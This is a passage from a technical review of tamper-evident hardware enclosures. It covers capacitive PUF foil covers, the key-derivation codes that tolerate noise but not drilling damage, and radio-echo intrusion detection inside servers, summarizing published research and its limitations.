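Taking 20 readings instead of ten doubles the time to 768 milliseconds and lowers the noise only to about 0.4 fF, so the team chose ten. It judged attacks using the setting in the last row, because a device in the field must work in both heat and cold.

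All the intervals have the same width, unlike the equally probable intervals of the Philips coating. The outer intervals of the Philips scheme are wide, so a node there could change a lot without leaving its interval. Equal widths make every node about equally sensitive to damage. They also require less exact knowledge of the bell curve, which helps a manufacturer that makes only small batches.

The drawback is that some symbols are more common than others. Min-entropy accounts for this by measuring uncertainty from the probability that the attacker's best guess is right. In the last setting it is 3.46 bits per node, so the best guess is right about one time in eleven.

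These totals assume that the nodes are independent. To test this, Immler and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty remains about one node if an attacker knows the nodes around it. With 32 intervals, 3.7 bits remained when the attacker knew the immediate neighbors and 3.1 bits when the attacker knew a wider area. The Gaussian formula gives about 3.9 bits for intervals of that width. The drop to 3.1 bits is a loss of about a fifth of the entropy, which the team calls minor.

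The evidence that the randomness comes from the cover itself is stronger. The team read each of the 115 covers at least 100 times with the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room and averaged the readings. It then read several covers with a second circuit board, and the two sets of values were almost perfectly correlated.

### From power-up to erasure

When the device starts, its memory holds only encrypted data. A microcontroller under the cover, which the paper calls the evaluation unit, first starts two alarm signals that the main processor will monitor from then on. One of them varies in frequency at random, so that an intruder cannot easily replace it with a fixed signal. The unit then goes through these steps:

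1. It checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits. Both ends of each electrode lead to the connector, so a signal that fails to arrive at the far end reveals a cut, and a signal that appears on a different electrode reveals a short circuit.
2. It measures the absolute capacitance of all 256 nodes by driving one electrode of a pair at a time. Each value must lie within 15 percent of the average.
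3. It measures the 128 differential nodes, combines the readings with the helper data and derives the key. The key decrypts the firmware and other secrets and confirms that nobody has altered them.
4. It keeps repeating the measurements for as long as the power is on.

The absolute measurement is meant to detect damage that affects both nodes of a pair about equally, since the effect of such damage partly cancels in the difference between them. It is not used for the key because its noise, about 30 fF, is as large as the whole random variation, and most of what it measures is the same on every cover.

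In the last step, the unit applies two limits to each differential node. One caps how far a value may move from its first reading after power-up, which catches slow changes. The other caps the change between consecutive readings. The check for breaks and short circuits is faster than a capacitance measurement and is meant to catch a sudden intrusion. If any check fails, the unit stops the alarm signals and erases the decrypted secrets.

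*A Measurement System for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Obermaier, Hiller and colleagues, 2018) described an earlier circuit on which this one is based. That circuit already combined the check for broken electrodes with the differential measurement. The 2019 version added the absolute measurement. It draws about 0.6 watts and uses only standard components.

A module without a battery also needs more complex software, because it has to rebuild its key at every start before it can use any of its secrets. *An embedded key management system for PUF-based security enclosures* describes such software, in which the PUF supplies a key-encryption key, used only to encrypt other keys.

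In the 2019 prototype, similar software runs on the evaluation unit. The main processor can have data decrypted by sending the number of a key, but it never receives the key. The unit also keeps its programs in separate areas of memory, so an attacker who takes over the program that handles communication cannot read the keys. The device combines the cover's key with a secret stored in the chip, so a copy of the cover's fingerprint would not be enough to start the device.

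### What holes and repairs did to the fingerprint

Immler and colleagues drilled into several covers and compared the readings before and after. A 0.3-millimeter hole cuts one driven and one receiving electrode. Cutting the driven electrode damages all 16 differential nodes of its pair, and cutting the receiving electrode damages one node in each of the eight driven pairs. One node belongs to both groups, so the total is 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 damaged nodes. At 3.46 bits per node, the hole destroys about 80 bits of min-entropy.

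The actual damage was greater than this minimum. On one cover, a hole near the center of a driven electrode changed the symbols of 47 nodes. On another, a hole near the beginning of a driven electrode changed 127 of the 128, because it disconnected a long piece of copper that disturbed the rest of the mesh. Two holes in the same cover had a similar effect. In one test, the team cut both electrodes of a driven pair at the same point, which partly restored the balance between them. The largest shifts fell from more than 130 fF to about 50 fF, but this was still several times the width of an interval, and the damage was also visible in the absolute measurement.

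Repairs made a much greater difference. The team reconnected the cut electrodes on two more covers, one with a 5-millimeter hole and one with a 0.3-millimeter hole. The table also shows how long an attacker would need to try every combination of the missing bits at a billion guesses per second.

| Damage | Differential nodes changed | Min-entropy destroyed | Time to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits | 38 million years |
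| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits | About 150 years |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 28 bits | Less than a second |

A thousand machines would cut the 150 years to about two months, and the paper acknowledges that a 62-bit search is now feasible. These times assume that the attacker has correct values for all the undamaged nodes, knows which nodes are damaged and knows nothing about their original values. Noise would make the search harder, but it would be easier if the damaged nodes' values had moved only a few intervals or if the error-correcting code repaired some of the damage.

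The absolute measurement clearly showed the damage in both repaired covers, so the device would have refused to start. Refusing to start would not protect the key from an attacker who had already captured the readings, the same problem that Tuyls and colleagues analyzed for the coating. Only 28 bits would be missing, and finding them is a trivial calculation. Immler and colleagues know of no way to capture the readings through a single 0.3-millimeter hole. The board lies more than 7 millimeters below the surface of the cover, and the shaft of a typical probing needle is about 0.5 millimeters thick, too wide for the hole. They expect an attacker to need several such holes or one of 3 to 6 millimeters. They also suggest using the absolute measurements to derive the key, so that damage visible only in those measurements would change the key too.

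In the repair tests the team gave the attacker several advantages:

- It had already removed the packaging from the chip under the 5-millimeter hole, and there was no heatsink in the way.
- It reconnected the receiving electrodes of that cover from the inside, before mounting it. A real attacker would have to reach them through the layer of driven electrodes or pull them out through the hole.
- It chose the position of the small repaired hole with the help of the cover's actual readings, which an attacker would not have.

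It also averaged hundreds of readings to remove the noise, and it had to switch off the check for broken electrodes to measure any cover with cut electrodes. Unless the electrodes were repaired, that check alone would have stopped the device.

Other choices favored the defender. The team assumed that nobody could remove the cover intact, and it did not consider the seam between cover and board. It also excluded holes narrower than 0.3 millimeters from its attacker model. Most of the results come from a single cover each, so they show what damage a hole can do but give little idea of how much that damage varies from cover to cover.

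The foil can be repaired partly because it is made from standard materials. Its copper tracks are much finer than those in the envelope of IBM's 4765, so a drill is less likely to miss them, but an attacker can reconnect them with thin wire. The IBM tracks are fragile and tear when someone tries to separate the envelope's layers. Immler and colleagues suggest mixing random particles into the plastic film, much as Philips did with its coating, or making the tracks from a material that is harder to repair. They were aiming for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the IBM module's certification.

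More nodes would also help, since a hole would leave more of the fingerprint unknown. Maringer and Hiller used the foil as their reference design and calculated that, in a practical scenario, a key with 128-bit security against such attacks needs at least 459 capacitances with three bits each, while the 2019 cover has only 128 capacitances.

### X-rays and the attacks nobody tried

An attacker who could read the fingerprint from outside would not need to drill. Immler and colleagues examined a cover with an X-ray system that electronics companies use to find faults in circuit boards. The copper shield did not block the view, and the images clearly showed the tracks and a 200 µm test hole. However, the team could not infer the capacitances from the images. The mesh looked regular everywhere, and the system could not resolve the fine roughness of the tracks.

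Even a sharper image might not be enough. A node's value depends on the sum of about 1,800 crossings, and an attacker would have to estimate each one from the image. The small errors would add up, and the total has to be accurate to a few femtofarads out of 50,000. This argument applies to random errors, since an error that affected two neighboring nodes equally would cancel in their difference, as it does in the cover's own measurement. The team limits its conclusion to the equipment it had.

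Several other attacks appear in the paper only as arguments:

- **Transplanting a piece of another cover.** An attacker could cut out part of the cover and fit a matching piece from a second one, or a specially made piece that needs fewer connections. The paper names this "Frankenstein" attack as a possible way to reduce the effect on the absolute measurement as well. The team's laser could not cut the material. It expects differences between manufacturers, and even between production batches, to give the replacement away.
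- **Probing the electrodes directly.** The attacker would have to open the shield in many places and connect to all the electrodes. Even a very good probe adds more than 20 fF, which is most of the spread between covers. In 2019 the team was building its own circuit to test whether this attack is feasible.
- **Removing the cover and measuring it elsewhere.** The resin, adhesive and bent edges should make the cover crack when someone pries it off. An attacker who succeeded would still have to build a measuring circuit that matched the original closely.
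- **Listening to the circuit.** The shields, heatsink and filters on the power supply should contain any stray signals, but the paper reports no measurements of them.

The team makes no prediction about chemical solvents, which it describes as outside its expertise. It also leaves the rest of the device to handle a power cut by an attacker during an intrusion, when the device would need enough stored energy to finish erasing its memory. The team describes the tests as a study of the concept and does not claim complete protection.

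### A measuring chip and a complete module

The circuit for the 2019 cover took up a good part of the board. A single chip would save space and leave fewer exposed connections between the cover and the processor that derives the key. Ferres, Immler and colleagues (2018) built such a chip with Fraunhofer IMS, a microelectronics institute, and described it in *Capacitive multi-channel security sensor IC for tamper-resistant enclosures*. They used a 350-nanometer process, which is decades old and cheap compared with the processes used for modern processors.

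The chip reads the nodes of a 16-by-16 mesh in 19.7 milliseconds. In theory it can detect differences of 0.035 fF, but noise limits it to 0.46 fF in practice. The circuit made of standard components needs 384 milliseconds to reduce its noise to a similar level, so the chip is almost 20 times as fast. A faster measurement shortens the device's start-up and leaves an intruder less time between checks while the device is running.

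*FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021) combines the envelope, a measuring chip and a new version of the key management software in the design of a single hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers. The paper describes integrating these parts as a previously unsolved problem. The design also covers shipment to the customer and re-enrolling the foil later, when its values have changed.

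The foil does not appear to have become a commercial product. In *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems* (July 2018), Hiller considered the basic questions settled and named turning the prototype into a product as the next task. Three years later, Garb and colleagues still presented their module as a step toward practical use. Fraunhofer EMFT's *Tamper Protection for Electronic Systems* describes the work with AISEC and IMS as ongoing development and lists administration and banking among possible fields of use. Fraunhofer researchers were still publishing on PUF-based tamper protection in 2025, including for satellite navigation.

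## Correcting noise without correcting an attack

A hole 0.3 millimeters across damages at least 23 of the foil's 128 differential nodes. An error-correcting code corrects wrong symbols whether noise or a drill caused them, so a strong enough code could repair all 23 symbols, and the drilled device would then start normally.

*New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions* (Immler and Uppund, 2019) proposed measuring this conflict by how far an attacker can shift a node's value, in multiples of the noise, before the device computes a wrong key. The paper compared existing schemes on a 128-node device given the statistics of the Philips coating, where the spread between sensors is 18 times the noise.

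One scheme used a Reed-Solomon code, a standard code that treats each symbol as either right or wrong. The scheme assigned each reading to one of 32 intervals, split the resulting symbols into four blocks and corrected up to seven wrong symbols per block. It could therefore correct up to 28 nodes, however large their errors. If no more than seven of the 23 nodes damaged by a hole fell into the same block, the code would correct every error the attack caused.

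Binary codes have a similar weakness. The Philips chip labels its eight intervals with a Gray code, so that a small shift flips only one bit. But the labels of the lowest and highest intervals, 000 and 100, also differ in only one bit, so a reading that jumps from one end of the scale to the other counts as a one-bit error, the same as a small shift.

### Equal probabilities or equal widths

The choice of intervals also affects how much damage goes unnoticed. If a designer divided the foil's readings into eight equally probable intervals, the two in the middle would each be 9.4 femtofarads (fF) wide. The two outermost would have no outer limit, so the designer would have to set one. Rejecting one reading in a thousand as too extreme would make them about 63 fF wide but, as Immler and Uppund point out, would also mean discarding 12 percent of devices with 128 nodes. The stored offset moves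 each reading to the middle of its interval, so damage could then shift a reading by up to 32 fF unnoticed in an outermost interval, but by less than 5 fF in a middle one.

Equally probable intervals can also leak information through the offsets. Immler, Hennig and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Aspects of Quantization and Tamper-Sensitivity for POKs* that a large offset can only come from a wide interval. For example, if a foil's helper data shows that a reading was 25 fF below the middle of its interval, the reading was about +41 fF or −91 fF, because only the two outermost intervals are wide enough. Values near +41 fF are about 40 times as common, so an attacker who sees the helper data can be almost certain of the symbol.

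The leak disappears if the device stores the reading's relative position instead of a distance. Maringer and Hiller use a rule of this kind that works for intervals of any width:

*w* = (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*q*)) / *p*,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of all readings below *x*, *q* is the lower border of the interval and *p* is the probability of the interval. A reading of +41 fF lies about a third of the way into the top interval, counted by probability, so the device stores 0.33. Every other interval also contains exactly one reading with that position, and the stored number does not favor any of them. At re-measurement, the device works out these eight possible readings and chooses the one nearest to the new measurement. The rank method described for the Philips coating follows the same principle, although Immler and Uppund report that the original Philips scheme leaked through the size of its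 offsets.

With equal widths the offsets leak very little, but some symbols occur more often than others, which can cause a different leak. If the device turns these symbols into bits and applies a standard error-correcting code, the code's helper data reveals part of the key.

### Codes that repair only small shifts

Noise usually pushes a reading into a neighboring interval, whereas a cut electrode can push it much further. A limited-magnitude code therefore corrects only shifts up to a chosen size. Immler and Uppund adapted such a code from flash memory, where a stored charge also tends to drift by one level at a time.

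Suppose the device should tolerate a shift of one interval in either direction. At enrollment it divides each interval number by three and protects only the remainder with a Reed-Solomon code. A node enrolled in interval 17 has remainder 2, because 17 = 5 × 3 + 2. Three later readings show what happens:

| New reading | Its remainder | Remainder after correction | Nearest interval with that remainder | Result |
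|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (noise) | 0 | 2 | 17 | Correct |
| 25 (damage) | 1 | 2 | 26 | Wrong key |
| 20 (damage) | 2 | 2 | 20 | Wrong key |

The code always restores the right remainder, but that remainder correctly identifies interval 17 only if the reading has moved by at most one interval. Protecting remainders also requires less helper data than protecting whole interval numbers.

Immler and Uppund compared six schemes, including these four. The last two columns give shifts in multiples of the noise.

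| Scheme | Secret bits | Failed keys per million | Largest unnoticed shift of one node | Largest unnoticed shift, all nodes added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths, no code | 267 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 692 |
| Equal widths, Reed-Solomon code | 122 | 0.06 | 148 | 4,352 |
| Equal probabilities, binary code | 320 | 0.28 | 112 | 2,994 |
| Equal widths, limited-magnitude code | 319 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 395 |

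Using no code gives better protection against damage than either of the standard codes, but it requires very wide intervals, which would have to be even wider on a device with more nodes. The limited-magnitude code allows intervals less than half as wide. Noise then puts about five of the 128 readings into the wrong interval at each start, and the code corrects them. The figure of 320 bits for equal probabilities is too favorable because it excludes any leak through the offsets.

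A device could also use an ordinary error-correcting code and then check how far each reading had moved. Immler and Uppund note that the device would then compute the correct key before rejecting it, which gives an intruder a chance to steal the key.

The limited-magnitude code does not stop an attacker who has captured the damaged readings, because the helper data that corrects the remainders for the owner also helps the attacker. If a hole destroys 23 nodes in the 319-bit scheme and the attacker has clean readings of the other 105, the helper data can supply the 23 missing remainders. The attacker then only has to guess which interval with the right remainder is correct for each destroyed node. By a rough calculation, that leaves about 42 bits, which would take an hour or two at a billion guesses per second.

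### The wiretap channel

Aaron Wyner analyzed a closely related problem in 1975. A sender, Alice, transmits a message to a receiver, Bob, while an eavesdropper, Eve, picks up a worse copy of the same signal. Wyner showed that Alice can choose a code that lets Bob recover the message while Eve learns almost nothing about it, even though Alice and Bob share no secret key. In a tamper-evident PUF, Alice corresponds to enrollment, Bob to the intact device at a later start, and Eve to an attacker reading the damaged barrier.

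The secrecy capacity is the largest number of secret bits per symbol that such a code can carry. When Eve's signal is a degraded version of Bob's, it equals

*C* = *I*(*A*;*B*) − *I*(*A*;*E*),

for the choice of input symbols that makes the difference largest. *I*(*A*;*B*), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Bob's reading reveals about Alice's symbol, and *I*(*A*;*E*) is the same for Eve's reading. The formula credits the owner only with what the attacker cannot also learn.

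In the Philips coating, for example, noise flips about 1 in 30 bits in the owner's reading, and noise and damage together flip about 14.7 percent of the bits in the attacker's. The owner's reading therefore gives 1 − *h*(1/30) = 0.79 bits of information about each enrolled bit, and the attacker's gives 1 − *h*(0.147) = 0.40 bits, where *h* is the binary entropy function. The difference is 0.39 bits per enrolled bit, so the 90-bit fingerprint of the actual chips could supply a key of about 35 bits, and a 128-bit key would need a fingerprint of at least 327 bits.

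To reach this limit, the code has to mix the key with random filler. In the simplest case, a designer hides one key bit *k* by choosing a random bit *r* and encoding *r* and *r* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ is the exclusive-or. The owner reads both bits and takes their exclusive-or to get *k*. An attacker who has lost either bit learns nothing about *k*. Larger wiretap codes extend this to many symbols, with enough filler to match the amount of information the attacker can read.

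### A polar code for the foil

In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) designed a wiretap code for the capacitive cover, using the measurements from the 115 covers and data from drilled and heated ones.

In the drilling data, one hole pushed many raw values in two groups of nodes beyond the circuit's range of ±134 fF. Subtracting each group's average, as the device normally does, brought the values back toward the center. After this correction, the hole was still visible as a cluster of scrambled symbols and a wider distribution. The standard deviation had grown by 10.5 fF, compared with 2.8 fF for heating from 0 to 60 °C.

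Garb and colleagues then simulated 100,000 fingerprints and estimated how likely each symbol was to turn into each of the others, first with only noise and temperature changes and then with drilling damage as well. The two resulting tables of probabilities are Bob's and Eve's channels, respectively. They chose equally probable intervals because the code needs all symbols to be equally common, although intervals of equal width caused fewer errors in their own comparison.

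Their code is a polar code, which turns many equally noisy symbols into some that are very reliable and others that are almost useless. The basic step combines two symbols, *u*₁ and *u*₂, into

*c*₁ = *u*₁ + α*u*₂ and *c*₂ = *u*₂,

where α is a constant and the arithmetic is that of a finite field, in which a sum or product of symbols is always another symbol. The decoder works out *u*₁ first. It needs both noisy readings to do so, which makes *u*₁ less reliable than a single symbol. Once it knows *u*₁, both readings give evidence about *u*₂, which is therefore more reliable. Seven rounds of this step turn the foil's 128 symbols into 128 positions of very unequal quality.

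The team found the quality of each position by simulating many decodings and counting the errors, once with Bob's channel and once with Eve's. With eight intervals and a limit of one error per million for each position, the positions divide as follows:

| Owner's reading | Attacker's reading | Positions | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 26 | Fixed value |
| Reliable | Reliable | 22 | Random filler |
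| Reliable | Full of errors | 80 | Secret symbols |

The 102 reliable positions hold three bits each, which gives the 306-bit secret in the paper's headline result. The secret provides less than 306 bits of security because the attacker can read 66 of the bits, which are filler, and can partly guess the other 240. Garb and colleagues estimate that an attacker would still have to search about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so a key derived from the secret has about 100 bits of security against drilling, whatever its length.

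In a further simulation at 20 °C, a simple decoder failed to recover the secret in four out of a million attempts. A decoder that tracked eight candidate solutions failed in one out of a million. The team designed the code for temperatures from +5 to +35 °C.

Relaxing the reliability requirement so that each position could fail one time in a thousand would have made 119 positions usable and raised the security estimate from 100 to 152 bits. Finer intervals lowered the estimate. It fell below 60 bits with 32 intervals and the strict reliability limit, because noise then accounts for more of the errors and the attacker's reading is not much worse than the owner's.

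### How many nodes a 128-bit key needs

In 2025, Maringer and Hiller calculated what the best possible code could achieve on a foil with a given number of nodes, without constructing such a code. They considered two attackers.

The digital attacker drills one hole and taps the wire that carries the digitized readings to the circuit that derives the key. This gives the attacker a single set of readings, as noisy as the device's own, before the device detects the damage and locks itself. The hole destroys 18 percent of the nodes, the same share as 23 out of 128.

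The analog attacker drills several holes, connects to the electrodes' own signals and measures them as often as necessary. Maringer and Hiller assume that this attacker can remove all noise but destroys 36 percent of the nodes. The 36 percent is simply twice the first figure, and no experiment supports it.

If the owner gets *I* bits from an intact node and the hole destroys a share *p* of the nodes, the digital attacker gets *I*(1 − *p*) bits per node on average. The secrecy capacity against this attacker is the difference, *I* × *p* bits per node. With eight equally probable intervals, the owner gets 2.98 of the 3 possible bits, so each node contributes 2.98 × 0.18 = 0.54 secret bits. By this measure, 239 nodes would be enough for a 128-bit key.

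That number holds only for very long codes, where random variation averages out. On a real foil, the designer needs a safety margin. The easiest case to calculate has two intervals, so each node holds one bit. With 1,938 nodes, the attacker loses 18 percent, or 349 bits, on average. The model assumes that each node is lost independently, so the actual number varies, with a standard deviation of 17 bits. For 128-bit security, the attacker's chance of an unusually small loss must be below 1 in 2¹²⁸, which requires a margin of about 13 standard deviations, or 221 bits. Subtracting this margin from 349 leaves 128 bits.

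A real hole cuts a definite number of electrodes, so the damage varies less than it does in this model. Maringer and Hiller acknowledge the simplification but expect the results to be fairly accurate.

The table gives their results for 128-bit security and one failed key in a million. The intervals are equally probable in every column except the last.

| Intervals per node | Digital attacker: nodes required at least | Digital attacker: nodes that suffice | Analog attacker: nodes that suffice | Analog attacker, equal widths: nodes that suffice |
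|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,038 | 1,938 | 1,938 | 1,938 |
| 4 | 606 | 1,399 | 1,399 | 2,305 |
| 8 | 459 | 1,508 | 1,511 | 1,679 |
| 16 | 420 | 2,194 | 5,983 | 1,355 |
| 32 | 401 | 2,150 | More than 20,000 | 2,184 |

The paper's two main figures, 459 and 1,400 nodes, are different kinds of bound. With eight intervals, no code can give 128-bit security on fewer than 459 nodes unless the helper data leaks. This is a converse bound, so 459 nodes may not be enough. The 1,400 figure is an achievability bound, which guarantees that a suitable code exists for four intervals. Its proof relies on randomly chosen codes and does not supply one that a small processor could decode. For eight intervals, the true minimum lies between 459 and 1,508 nodes.

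Finer intervals help the analog attacker, who measures more precisely than the device. Noise makes the owner unsure of many symbols that this attacker knows exactly. With 32 equally probable intervals, the attacker's advantage on the intact nodes outweighs the loss of the destroyed ones. Intervals of equal width delay this effect because they avoid the very narrow intervals in the middle. Maringer and Hiller recommend hardware that makes analog measurements impossible.

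Improving reliability requires far fewer additional nodes than improving security. Reducing the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises the minimum for eight intervals from 459 to 539 nodes. If a hole destroyed only 10 percent of the nodes, the minimum would rise to 850.

The existing foil's 128 nodes are less than a third of the minimum and about an eleventh of the number that certainly suffices. Reaching the node counts in the table by adding electrodes of the same width would not be enough, because a hole would then destroy too small a share of the nodes. On a mesh with 27 driven pairs and 52 receiving electrodes, a hole that cuts one electrode in each layer destroys 78 of the 1,404 nodes, which is less than 6 percent, compared with 18 percent in the calculation. The tracks would also have to be finer, so that the same hole cuts several electrodes in each layer. Maringer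 and Hiller consider this reduction in track width feasible.

### Why the polar code cannot provide 100 bits

Maringer and Hiller also show that the security estimate of Garb and colleagues must be wrong for a hole that destroys 23 nodes. With eight intervals, each node holds at most three bits, so the attacker is missing at most 23 × 3 = 69 bits. Apart from the small effect of noise, no code can increase the attacker's uncertainty beyond the information the hole destroyed. The code's fixed positions and the leak through the offsets reduce the 69 bits further.

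Their converse bound leads to the same conclusion. It requires at least 389 nodes for 100-bit security with one failed key in a million, and the foil has only 128. The polar code therefore either leaks substantially through its helper data or is insecure in some other way. Garb and colleagues misestimated the search by adding up a term for each position based on how often the attacker decodes it wrongly. Errors in a polar code depend on one another. One wrong symbol can spoil many later ones, so an attacker who corrects the first may get the rest right.

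Garb and colleagues argued that leaks matter less because the helper data is stored inside the enclosure. An attacker who knew every capacitance but could not read the helper data could not compute the key. But security would then depend on keeping stored data secret, which the PUF was supposed to make unnecessary.

The 69-bit figure is for the smallest damage from an unrepaired hole. Some drilled covers had many more changed nodes, but a designer has to plan for the attacker who does the least damage. The German information security agency BSI recommends at least 120 bits. A million machines, each making a billion guesses per second, would search 2⁶⁹ possibilities in about a week.

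### Repairs, drift and altered helper data

Neither paper models an attacker who repairs the foil. The repaired 0.3-millimeter hole changed only 8 of the 128 nodes. If a repaired hole always changed about 6 percent of the nodes, a 128-bit key would need almost 700 nodes even by the formula for very long codes, and considerably more with the safety margin. Both papers also leave out holes much narrower than 0.3 millimeters. Garb and colleagues note that lasers can make such holes, and expect thick casings and resin to keep probes away from the board.

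Maringer and Hiller treat noise as independent from node to node. Temperature, moisture and aging can shift many nodes together, but they assume the device has already removed these effects. Any remaining drift makes the owner's reading worse and can suddenly cause more errors than the code can correct, so a foil that meets the target of one failure in a million in the laboratory may fail far more often in the field. The values of neighboring nodes are also partly correlated, which gives the attacker some information about the destroyed ones.

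Maringer and Hiller also assume that nobody alters the helper data. The signatures in the Philips scheme are meant to stop this attack. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that altered helper data can affect how the decoder behaves or weaken the key's security. Immler and Uppund also leave out this attack, because they expect an attacker to damage the enclosure before reaching the stored data.

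## Anti-tamper radio: the echo pattern inside a server

A foil cover can protect one circuit board, but a server contains several boards as well as drives, fans and cables, and technicians sometimes have to open it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested the server's own metal case as the barrier, with two small antennas inside, one to send a radio signal and one to receive it. The signal bounces off the walls and everything between them, and the pattern of echoes at the receiving antenna is the fingerprint. A foreign object changes the pattern by adding some echoes and blocking others. A monitoring circuit compares each new reading with a stored reference, and the server deletes its secrets if the difference is too large.

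The system is tamper-responsive and, unlike the capacitive foil, needs a battery. Staat and colleagues count even a brief loss of power as an intrusion, because someone could have altered the monitoring circuit while it was off. However, a few antennas can cover a large, irregular space, and an owner can add them to an existing machine and record a new reference after a repair.

### Why the response depends on everything in the case

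The signal reaches the receiving antenna by many routes. If route *n* delivers a wave of strength *a*ₙ after a delay τₙ (tau), the total response at frequency *f* is

*H*(*f*) = Σ *a*ₙ · e^(−j2π*f*τₙ).

The exponential term describes how far each wave is through its cycle when it arrives. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive half a cycle apart cancel.

Suppose there were only two routes of equal strength, one 30 cm longer than the other. At 3 gigahertz (GHz) the wavelength is 10 cm, so the difference is three wavelengths and the waves reinforce each other. At 3.5 GHz the difference is three and a half wavelengths, and they cancel. If something lengthened the longer route by 1 cm, the cancellation would move to about 3.39 GHz. A real server case has many routes, which produce an irregular curve of peaks and dips across the band. A thin needle scatters only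 a little of the wave, but in a case with reflective walls the signal passes the needle many times before it fades.

Staat and colleagues measured the strength of the response at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, where the waves are roughly 3 to 14 cm long. Each sweep took about 250 milliseconds, and they averaged ten sweeps. To compare a new strength *b* with the reference strength *a* at one frequency, they used a distance that simplifies to

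*d* = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²).

The distance *d* is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. Because it depends only on their ratio, a change in a deep dip counts as much as the same relative change at a peak. Averaging *d* over all frequencies gives one number for the whole reading.

### Needles in an empty box

To make the attacks repeatable, the team used a robot that lowered metal needles through a grid of holes in the lid. The team started with an empty aluminum box, 60 by 31 by 11 cm, and later used a working server.

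| Test environment | Needle diameter | Depth | Holes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 0.3 mm | Up to 56 mm | 84 | Noticeable change from about 10 mm |
| Empty box | 0.1 to 2 mm | Three depths | 21 | Even 0.1 mm detectable at 16 mm |
| Box with radio-absorbing mat | 0.3 mm | 45 mm | 416 | Detectable in every hole, by a smaller margin |
| Running server | 1 mm | 40 mm | 117 | 114 to 116 holes detected |

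The first centimeter of a needle barely changed the echo pattern because the measurement is not very sensitive within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall. Beyond that, the change grew roughly in proportion to the needle's depth and diameter. This is a problem in a server because the main circuit board lies close to the bottom of the case. Staat and colleagues expect the board's underside to be open to attack unless the manufacturer redesigns the machine.

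A needle is easiest to detect in an empty metal box because the echoes last longest there. A circuit board or an absorbing mat shortens them and leaves a smaller margin for detection. Even when the real server was switched off, its echoes faded about as quickly as those in the box with the mat.

The result for the 0.1-millimeter needle, which is about as thick as a hair, comes from 21 holes along the line between the antennas, where the needle is probably easier to detect. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *When the hardware traps criminals* (2022), the system detected this needle only in some positions, and more easily near the receiving antenna. The researchers therefore advise placing antennas as close as possible to the components that most need protection.

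Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release *Radio waves for the detection of hardware tampering* (2022) states that the system reliably detected a 0.3-millimeter needle inserted 1 cm or deeper while the computer was running. Staat and colleagues report that sensitivity only for the empty box. In the running server, their needle was more than three times as thick and went four times as deep.

### Ten days in a running server

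A running server disturbs its own echoes because its fan blades move, its metal expands with heat and its electronics emit interference. The team used a Dell PowerEdge 2850, measuring 45 by 76 by 9 cm. When they plugged it in, the power supply fans changed the response abruptly, and the main fans changed it again when the server started. Between these jumps the response stayed fairly steady.

The server's internal parts left room for a needle under only 170 of the holes in its lid. With the fans off, the team found that a 1-millimeter needle hardly affected the response in one region of the case, which other components shaded from the antennas. The team excluded this region from later tests, along with two holes where moving air might have moved the needle. The detection rates come from the remaining 117 holes, so they leave out nearly a third of the places where a needle could go in. Protecting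 the shaded region would take more antennas.

For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted the needle while the processors alternated between idling and full load in a cycle of about three hours. Their temperature swung by more than 20 °C, and the deviation from the reference rose and fell with it. At times, a needle in an idle server caused no more deviation than heavy computing did without one.

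The team reduced this overlap by ignoring unstable frequencies. Before the test, it took 300 readings of the untouched server under random loads and recorded the largest distance from the reference at each frequency. It then dropped the 30 percent of frequencies with the largest distances, leaving 350. A manufacturer could calibrate each server this way without drilling into it or staging any other trial intrusion.

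The team set the alarm threshold high enough that no reading of the untouched server exceeded it. The system then detected the needle in 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, depending on the time. A pair of ultra-wideband radio chips, which cost less than $5 each, detected it in 90 to 108 holes, or 77 to 92 percent. The chips took about 700 milliseconds per reading, compared with 250 for the laboratory instrument.

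An attacker needs only one hole that the system misses. The needle's effect differed widely among the three holes the team examined most closely, but it stayed stable over time. Since much of this difference comes from the layout of the case, an attacker could probably look for weak positions on an identical server before touching the real one.

### False alarms and a drifting baseline

This test produced no false alarms because the team set the threshold using the same readings on which it counted the alarms. A manufacturer would have to fix the threshold in advance. Ten days is also too short to reveal rare errors. A system that gave a false alarm every two weeks on average would have about an even chance of getting through ten days without one. One false alarm per server per year would still mean almost three a day in a data center with 1,000 servers, and each would delete the affected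 server's secrets. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, the researchers later extended the measurements to a month.

The server also stayed in one place. Shipping it from the factory to a customer would expose it to larger changes in temperature and humidity, as well as vibration and knocks. Staat and colleagues leave these conditions to future work, but a designer needs to know their effect before choosing a threshold. In the university's article, Tobisch hopes that machine learning can distinguish harmless changes from intrusions.

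Slow aging is harder to allow for. The monitoring circuit could regularly replace its reference with a recent reading, so that gradual drift never triggers an alarm. But an attacker could then advance a probe in very small steps, waiting after each one for the reference to update. The capacitive cover limits this attack by also checking how far each value has moved since power-up. On a server that runs for months, the limit would again have to allow for all the legitimate drift in that time.

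### Plastic needles and other untested attacks

Staat and colleagues tested only fully metallic objects. They point out that an attacker could use a needle made of a plastic that lets radio waves through, with a very thin wire along it to carry the signal. Wires less than 0.05 millimeters thick, half the diameter of the thinnest needle tested, are commercially available. For an attack that only has to connect two contacts, a plastic needle with a small metal tip would be enough. Both designs would put much less metal in the path of the radio waves than the objects tested.

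Several other conditions in the tests differ from a real attack or a finished product:

- The holes were already in the lid when the team recorded the reference. The team expects drilling into a running server to disturb the response noticeably, but did not test it.
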